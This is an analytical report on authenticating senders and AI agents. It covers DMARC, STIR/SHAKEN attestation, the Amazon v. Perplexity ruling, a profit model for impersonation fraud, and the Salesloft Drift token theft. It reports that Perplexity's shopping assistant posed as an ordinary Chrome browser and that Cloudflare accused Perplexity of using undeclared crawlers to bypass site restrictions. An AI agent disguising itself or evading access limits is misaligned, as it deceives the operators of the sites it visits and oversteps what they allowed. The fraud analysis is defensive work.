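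The rules did much less to increase enforcement, because a sender can comply by publishing a policy of `none`. About a fifth of the DMARC records in Berezin's 2026 scan contained only that policy and no address for reports. Even DHS's first deadline had required such an address.

The providers had a reason not to demand `reject` from every bulk sender, since many companies would then have lost genuine mail that passed through mailing lists.

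### Caller ID: how well the carrier knows the caller

Telephone networks have a similar problem, because a caller can make a false number appear on the recipient's screen. The US addresses this with STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which carriers sign calls. If Ana phones Belmar from her desk, Acme's carrier signs a token containing her number and the carrier's name. The token travels with the call, and Belmar's carrier checks the signature.

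The token also contains one of three attestation levels, which state how much the signing carrier knows. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets out the definitions in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules:

| Level | Carrier can identify its customer | Carrier has verified the customer's right to the number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | Acme got its number from the carrier that signs the call |
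| B (partial) | Yes | No | Acme calls through one carrier with a number from another |
| C (gateway) | No | No | A carrier passes on a call from abroad |

Mail authentication has no such levels. The levels come closer to what Belmar wants to know about an agent, because the signer states how well it knows the party behind the request. Orbit could similarly state whether it has checked Ana's identity or only her email address. But an A is still the carrier's own claim. It also covers only the customer and the number, so a company that makes illegal calls from its own number can correctly receive an A.

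### Missing and lost signatures

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share the company has recorded. The data cover calls received by hundreds of carriers that use its software. Calls with level A made up 33.8% of the total, up from 25.7% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025).

More than 550 carriers joined the call-signing system in 2025, compared with a little over 100 the year before, according to STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs it. Most joined between June and September, and the total now exceeds 1,900. A 2024 FCC order probably contributed to the increase by requiring each carrier's calls to be signed with its own certificate. The FCC had previously allowed carriers to use another company's.

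Many signatures never reach the recipient. The token can travel only over internet-based (IP) networks, so a call loses its signature if it passes through even one older switch. The call-analytics company TNS (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, about 85% of the traffic between the seven largest US carriers was signed, compared with around 20% for smaller ones. These figures don't show how many of the unsigned calls had lost a signature and how many never had one.

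Some of the losses may be deliberate. TransNexus suspects that certain carriers route calls through older equipment to hide that they signed them. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes one proposed remedy, which is to send the token separately over the internet so that the receiving carrier can get it even if the call passes through an old switch.

### Robocalls with the top level

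A robocall is an automated call, often with a recorded message. In August 2026, 3.2% of all calls in TransNexus' data were robocalls. The share was 1.6% for calls with level A, 3.8% for B and 7.8% for C. An A is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that a call is wanted.

The picture looks worse if one starts from the bad calls:

| Calls | Share with level A | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal calls | 48% | Industry data cited by the FCC |
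| Confirmed spoofed calls | 17% | TNS |
| Calls signed by the ten carriers with the highest robocall rates | 71% | TransNexus |

The first and last rows include calls that may have deserved an A, because the caller had the right to use the number. The second row is more damaging because a carrier that gives an A to a spoofed call has vouched for something false.

In the best-known case, the carrier Lingo Telecom gave level A to 3,978 spoofed calls that used an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's own claim to have a right to the numbers.

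Resellers cause another problem. A carrier that sells service through a reseller may know only the reseller, not the caller. Similarly, if another company's app used Orbit's agent, Orbit would know the company but not necessarily Ana.

The FCC's May 2026 proposal would specify what a carrier must do before using each level. For example, a carrier could accept a certificate from the company that assigned the number to the caller. This resembles a delegation chain, because the company with authority over the number signs the evidence.

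Punishment for false attestations seems rare. STI-GA reports that 99 carriers lost their authorization in 2025 over unpaid fees, another 99 over missing financial data, and seven after the FCC deleted their entries from a required database. It gives no figure for false attestations. Even when the attestation level is wrong, the signature identifies the carrier that signed the call, so investigators can trace it faster.

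### Who could make agents identify themselves

Several kinds of organization have enough power over agent operators to impose a similar rule:

| Who | What they could require | Who might be shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Large shops and platforms | A declared agent, or use of the platform's own interface | Agents that compete with the platform's own |
| Content networks such as Cloudflare | A valid signature on each request | Small operators and people who run agents at home |
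| Payment networks | Registration before an agent can pay | Agents that the network rejects |
| Governments | A registered owner for each agent | People without an accepted identity, and foreign operators |

It matters a lot whether operators need someone's permission to authenticate. Google's mail rules require records that any domain owner can publish without applying to Google. A rule requiring Web Bot Auth could work the same way, since Orbit can put a key on its own website. Visa's protocol, by contrast, relies on a list of agents that Visa has approved.

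Approval gives Belmar some protection against lookalike domains, and Visa could later remove an operator that cheats. But whoever runs the list can favor its own products or charge for entry. Even the smallest carriers pay at least $450 a year to take part in STIR/SHAKEN. Orbit could afford that, but a student who has written an agent for personal use might not bother.

Gatekeepers and operators also disagree about what counts as an agent that must identify itself. In August 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity, an AI search company, from its list of verified bots and accused it of using undeclared crawlers to get around websites' restrictions. Perplexity replied that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling the web. Cloudflare didn't need a court's approval to act, and its decision could affect Perplexity's access to every site that relied on the list.

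Approval does not guarantee that an operator is trustworthy. The telephone system has an official list of carriers, fees and a governing body, yet some approved carriers still vouch for spoofed calls. For most visits, Belmar would probably do better to accept any operator that signs with its own key and then judge it by its record. It could reserve approved lists for payments, where one bad request costs more.

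### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity over the same question in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon objected that the assistant entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. It argued that this violated computer hacking laws and that a shop should be able to decide whether to admit agents. Perplexity argued that the assistant acts for the user, with the user's permission, and so has the same right as the user to use the site.

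A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which bars conduct while a case continues. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted it on 4 August 2026. The court found Amazon unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of those laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. In the court's view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges also thought that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

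Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The ruling settled only the injunction. The lawsuit was still under way when the injunction was lifted (Begeek, *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web*, 2026), so Amazon could still win at trial.

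Rijo concludes that no statute lets retailers bar such agents. That goes further than the ruling, which assessed Amazon's chances of winning under hacking laws early in the case. The reasoning may also fit Orbit's agent less well, because it runs on Orbit's servers, while Comet's assistant works inside the user's own browser. A court might therefore find it harder to say that only Ana is visiting Belmar.

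The court's view that the user is the visitor also assumes that a user sent the agent. In a lawsuit, the parties can establish this afterwards with evidence, but Belmar has to decide within seconds, and an agent that presents itself as Chrome gives the hotel no evidence that Ana sent it. Even if hacking laws don't require agents to identify themselves as agents, Belmar can give them a reason to, for example by holding a room without a deposit only for agents that sign their requests.

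## Loss records and prices: what a false identity costs and earns

Rules that make senders authenticate also change what a fraudster has to pay for a false identity. A simple model gives the expected profit from one attempt:

```
profit = p × G - s - C / n

p   chance that the attempt succeeds
G   gain if it does
s   cost of preparing and sending the message
C   cost of getting the identity
n   number of attempts before receivers block it
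```

Suppose a fraudster poses as Belmar and emails companies a €5,000 invoice with his own bank account on it. He can forge belmar.example, register belmar-hotel.example, or break into the mailbox of a Belmar clerk. With some invented numbers, his choices look like this:

| Identity | p | p × G | s | C | n | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged domain | 0.20% | €10 | €1 | €0 | Any number | €9 |
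| Lookalike domain | 0.16% | €8 | €1 | €20 | 20 | €6 |
| Stolen account | 1.00% | €50 | €1 | €900 | 20 | €4 |

The clerk's mailbox is the most convincing because it contains real invoices and past conversations with customers, but it also costs the most. Forging the sending domain is the most profitable option as long as nobody checks it.

Now Belmar publishes a DMARC policy of `reject`, and most receivers enforce it. The forger's chance of success drops to 0.01%, so he loses 50 cents per attempt. He switches to the lookalike domain and makes €6, so authentication has cut his best profit by only a third. If mail filters then start blocking a lookalike after four messages instead of 20, its profit falls to €2, and the stolen account becomes his most profitable option.

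With these numbers, the stolen account is also a better choice than either alternative for any gain above €5,625, even if nobody authenticates mail.

The model gives the profit per attempt, not the total profit. A forger can write to a million strangers, while a stolen mailbox works best on the few hundred people who know its owner. The model also leaves out the risk of arrest and the cost of laundering the money. We can still compare its predictions with records. As authentication spreads, more malicious mail should pass the checks, and losses should fall by less than the number of forgeries.

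### Business email compromise

In business email compromise, a criminal uses a false or hijacked business contact to get someone to send money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Only investment fraud caused larger reported losses in 2025. The averages in this table come from dividing losses by complaints:

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
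|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Losses in 2025 were 3% higher than in 2023, the last year before Google and Yahoo's rules for bulk senders. This is only weak evidence that criminals moved to other identities, because losses might have grown much faster without the rules, and most domains still don't ask receivers to block forgeries.

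The category also mixes all three identities in the model. The FBI's definition covers compromised email accounts, phone numbers and virtual meeting applications. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* adds criminals who forge a victim's domain. In one 2025 case, a home buyer in Missouri received a compromised email from the "title company" with wire instructions for over $1.3 million. In another, buyers sent over $449,000 after receiving an email that impersonated their attorneys. DMARC could have stopped the second email if it forged the attorneys' exact domain, but the FBI doesn't say whether it did.

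Some related losses are counted under other crime types, because each complaint gets only one. Phishing and spoofing form a separate category, with 191,561 complaints and $216 million in losses. The FBI also reports about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, with $360 million in losses, and links them to criminals who pose as a bank's support staff.

A victim's loss can also be larger than the criminal's gain. In 2025, an FBI team tried to stop $1.16 billion in transfers from 3,900 frauds of several kinds, and banks froze 58% of the money. The bank account that receives the money is itself an identity, and criminals can't keep using it once a bank freezes it. A month after the Missouri fraud, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank had already frozen the account, so the city's bank could recall the wire. The account belonged to a victim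 of a different scam who had been following the criminals' instructions.

### How much malicious mail passes the checks

The best academic figures are several years old. Luo, Young and colleagues (2024) studied, in *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, more than 800,000 phishing emails that reached employees of thousands of organizations in three separate months of 2020 and 2021. Some of the researchers worked for Barracuda, which sells email security and supplied the data. *Analysing the fall 2020 Emotet campaign* (2020) covers emails that spread one malicious program, Emotet.

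Newer figures come from vendors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Darktrace Flags 32 Million Phishing Emails in 2025 as Identity Attacks Intensify* and Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024) both report counts by the security company Darktrace. Cloudflare gives a figure for unwanted mail in general. Darktrace and Cloudflare both sell filters that check more than authentication, so they benefit if customers conclude that authentication isn't enough.

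| Malicious mail | Period | Check | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet emails whose receivers checked SPF | Autumn 2020 | SPF | 9.45% |
| Phishing delivered to Barracuda's customers | January 2020 | SPF or DKIM | 23.3% |
| Phishing delivered to Barracuda's customers | January 2020 | DMARC | 10.4% |
| Phishing in Darktrace's data | Reported in August 2024 | DMARC | 62% |
| Phishing in Darktrace's data | 2025 | DMARC | 70% |
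| Unwanted mail in Cloudflare's data | Not given | Authentication checks | 89% |

The increase fits the model, but the samples differ too much to show how large it was. Darktrace's rise from 62% to 70% is a better comparison because both figures come from one company, though its customers and methods may have changed.

The share can also rise without any change in what attackers do. Suppose attackers send 1,000 phishing emails, of which 700 forge a domain and fail DMARC, while 300 come from domains the attackers control and pass. If receivers block 600 of the forgeries, 400 emails are left and 75% of them pass, up from 30%. A high pass rate among delivered phishing could therefore mean that DMARC is working well and blocking forgeries, so it doesn't prove that DMARC has failed.

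Even one company's figures can vary widely depending on which messages are counted. Cloudflare's 2026 threat report found that 46% of observed emails failed DMARC, according to IT Brief Australia, but the company's published pass rate for early 2026 was about 89%, so only about 11% didn't pass.

Luo and colleagues also measured clean mail, which the vendors' figures leave out. In January 2020, only 30.0% of it passed DMARC, about three times the rate for phishing. The lack of a pass was weak evidence of phishing, because 70% of clean mail and 90% of phishing had none. When the researchers built a phishing detector, the authentication results were its least useful signals. They might be more useful now that many more legitimate senders authenticate.

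A more direct measure is how attackers choose their sender address. In *PiMRef*, Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025) looked at PhishPot, an open collection of phishing emails. In 90% of the emails, the attacker imitated somebody from an account or domain that the attacker controlled. The other 10% had a forged sender address. People choose which emails to add to such a collection, so the exact split may not hold for all phishing. The researchers think imitation takes less effort, since the attacker only has to write an email.

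### Lookalike domains and stolen accounts

Spammers usually register domains in bulk and publish SPF records to make them look harmless, according to *Early Detection of Spam Domains with Passive DNS and SPF* (2022). Once receivers have recognized a campaign, later campaigns from the same domain fail, and the spammer needs a new domain. In the model, this case has a low C and a low n.

Good lookalike domains are harder to replace, because only a few names closely resemble belmar.example. *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (2019) examined suspicious emails that customers of a large European financial organization had forwarded to it. The paper suggests that blocking the closest imitations may force attackers to use less convincing ones. The next domain might cost the same €20 but fool fewer people.

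Only 1.6 million (5%) of the 32 million phishing emails that Darktrace detected in 2025 came from new domains. Since 70% of the emails passed DMARC, at least 65% must have passed it from domains that weren't new. Attackers could have sent these from domains they registered long before, free mail accounts or stolen accounts, but the published figures don't separate them.

A single stolen account can be very profitable. *An application of cyberpsychology in business email compromise* (2020) describes a case at the company Unatrac. In April 2018, its chief financial officer typed a password into a fake Microsoft login page. The intruders found real invoice templates in the mailbox and sent false invoices from it to the finance department. They also changed the mailbox's settings and moved incoming messages so that the officer wouldn't notice. The department made 15 payments, totaling $11 million.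 Sender authentication doesn't protect against a stolen mail password, because the messages come from the real account.

It's unclear how common such cases are. Luo and colleagues found fewer than 50 phishing emails from the published address ranges of Gmail and Outlook, and suggest that the large providers control outgoing mail tightly. But they counted only phishing emails with links. A false invoice may contain no link, so they could have missed the messages for which a stolen account is most useful.

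Reliable prices are scarcer than counts, but one experiment provides an example. Czybik and colleagues spent about €30 on web hosting and were able to send authenticated mail as 26,095 domains, which is about a tenth of a cent per domain. When hosting is careless, using someone else's genuine domain can therefore cost far less than registering a lookalike.

### When a new name is free

If blocking a name only makes a fraudster pick another, receivers have to be careful with every name they don't know. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes this problem with game theory. In its model, many players meet repeatedly at random and can cooperate or cheat. They stay in the game for a limited time, occasionally make mistakes, and can change their names.

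If players punish a cheater by refusing to cooperate with that name, the cheater can come back under a new one, so no punishment can be worse than the treatment newcomers get. If newcomers are treated as well as everyone else, cheating brings no lasting penalty. Players can still cooperate a great deal if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning they accept poor treatment until they have a good record. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium, or stable pattern of behavior, sustains significantly more cooperation, so when names are free, even honest newcomers face some distrust.

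For Belmar, the newcomers are agent operators. Suppose an unknown operator can gain €300 by cheating the hotel on one booking, and a new domain costs €10. If Belmar blocks the domain after one fraud, starting again must cost the operator at least €290 on top of the new domain, or cheating will be profitable. If Belmar notices only after five frauds, the extra cost must be at least €1,490. Faster detection therefore lets the hotel ask less of honest newcomers.

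Belmar could impose that cost in several ways:

| Method | Cost to an honest newcomer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Worse terms at first, such as full prepayment | Less attractive bookings until it has a record | A fraudster can behave well until the terms improve |
| Entry fee | The fee | Shuts out small operators |
| Deposit | The use of the money while Belmar holds it | Someone has to decide when the operator forfeits it |
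| One name per person | Proving once that it has no other name | Fraudsters can borrow other people's identities |

A deposit looks best for honest operators because they get it back. But an operator that deals with a thousand hotels can't leave €290 at each, so the hotels would need a shared deposit and a common way to settle disputes. A bank or payment network can serve a similar purpose by vouching for operators, if a lost approval is expensive to replace.

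In 2008, Ford and Strauss proposed the last method in the table. They argue that people usually misbehave online because they can discard an identity and get another, not because they are anonymous. They suggest "pseudonym parties", events that people attend in person to get one pseudonym each. A site could then ban a pseudonym without knowing whose it is. This would suit Ana if she ran her own agent, but it is less suitable for companies because one person can set up many companies.

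Reputation deters small frauds better than large ones. If Orbit expects to earn €2,000 a year from Belmar's guests, it has little reason to risk that income for a €300 fraud, but it might for a €50,000 one. Belmar should therefore limit how much credit it gives even to an operator with a perfect record. Distrust of new names also makes an old, trusted name more valuable to a thief, who can use it without meeting the demands placed on newcomers.

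### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

In August 2025, an attacker used the access granted to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams, to take data from Drift's customers. These customers had authorized Drift to use their records at Salesforce, a service where companies keep information about their clients. Drift held an OAuth token for each authorization. In the terms used for Belmar, Salesforce was the relying party, Drift's customers were the principals, and Salesloft was the operator.

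Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the attack, give the later dates. The earlier steps come from Salesloft's investigation, as The Record reports:

1. From March to June, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, where the company stored program code.
2. The attacker got into Drift's cloud servers and took its customers' tokens.
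3. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. On 9 August, other stolen tokens gave access to a very small number of Google mail accounts.
4. The attacker searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other systems.
5. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens.

Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to CyberScoop. The Hacker News (2025) reported that only 22 companies had confirmed by September that the attack affected them. Some of the organizations Google knew of may have lost nothing, and the count of 22 leaves out any affected company that did not disclose it.

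Each customer had authorized Drift and the stolen tokens were valid, so the attacker didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's software. Salesforce could have verified every token and still given the attacker the data.

But the requests did look unusual. Of the 20 network addresses that Google linked to the attack, 18 were exits from Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Some requests came from a program that called itself "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". Several controls could have limited the damage, though each has a gap:

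| Control | Likely effect | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers | Blocks requests through Tor | The attacker sends requests from inside those servers |
| Proof of possession | Makes a copied token useless without Drift's private key | The attacker steals or uses the key as well |
| Narrower permissions | Leaves less data to export | Drift needs some of the data to work |
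| Limits on bulk exports | Gives staff more time to notice | The attacker exports slowly |
| Short-lived access tokens | Makes stolen copies expire | The attacker also has refresh tokens and gets new ones |

Restricting the network addresses would probably have stopped most of the requests as the attacker sent them. An attacker already inside Drift's cloud servers might have got around the restriction, but only by continuing to use those servers, where Salesloft could have noticed. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to set session timeouts, replace their credentials and search their records for exposed passwords. Keeping passwords out of those records would have made it harder for the attacker to reach other systems.

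The model helps explain why an operator like Drift is an attractive target. Suppose the months of preparation cost the attacker €140,000, an invented figure. That is €200 for each of 700 organizations, far less than it would cost to break into each one separately. If Orbit stored tokens for thousands of guests and employers, a thief could spread the cost of one break-in over all of them.

### What losses and prices leave out

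To test the model properly, we would need to know how often each kind of identity succeeds. The FBI's figures don't show this because they count complaints, not attempts, and many victims never complain. People who lose a lot may also be more likely to report it. The average loss per complaint was about $123,000 in 2025, while the average payment request in Cloudflare's data was about $49,000. Cloudflare's figure covers what criminals asked for, not what they received.

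The FBI also has no category for frauds that involve a false agent identity. It applied the label "AI related" to 22,364 complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, but the label covers any complaint that mentions AI. It would include a victim of a cloned voice but not a hotel cheated by an agent it took for a person. Thefts like the one from Drift are also hard to value, because the stolen passwords may lead to losses months later at companies that never used Drift.

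Advertised prices for stolen accounts are even harder to interpret. A seller can ask any price, sell the same password to ten buyers, or have nothing to sell. A typical price is also a poor guide to the value of the best accounts, such as the stolen mailbox that cost Unatrac $11 million. A falling price could mean that accounts have become easier to steal or that buyers can do less with them. To tell which, we would need to know how many accounts were sold and how much the buyers made from them.
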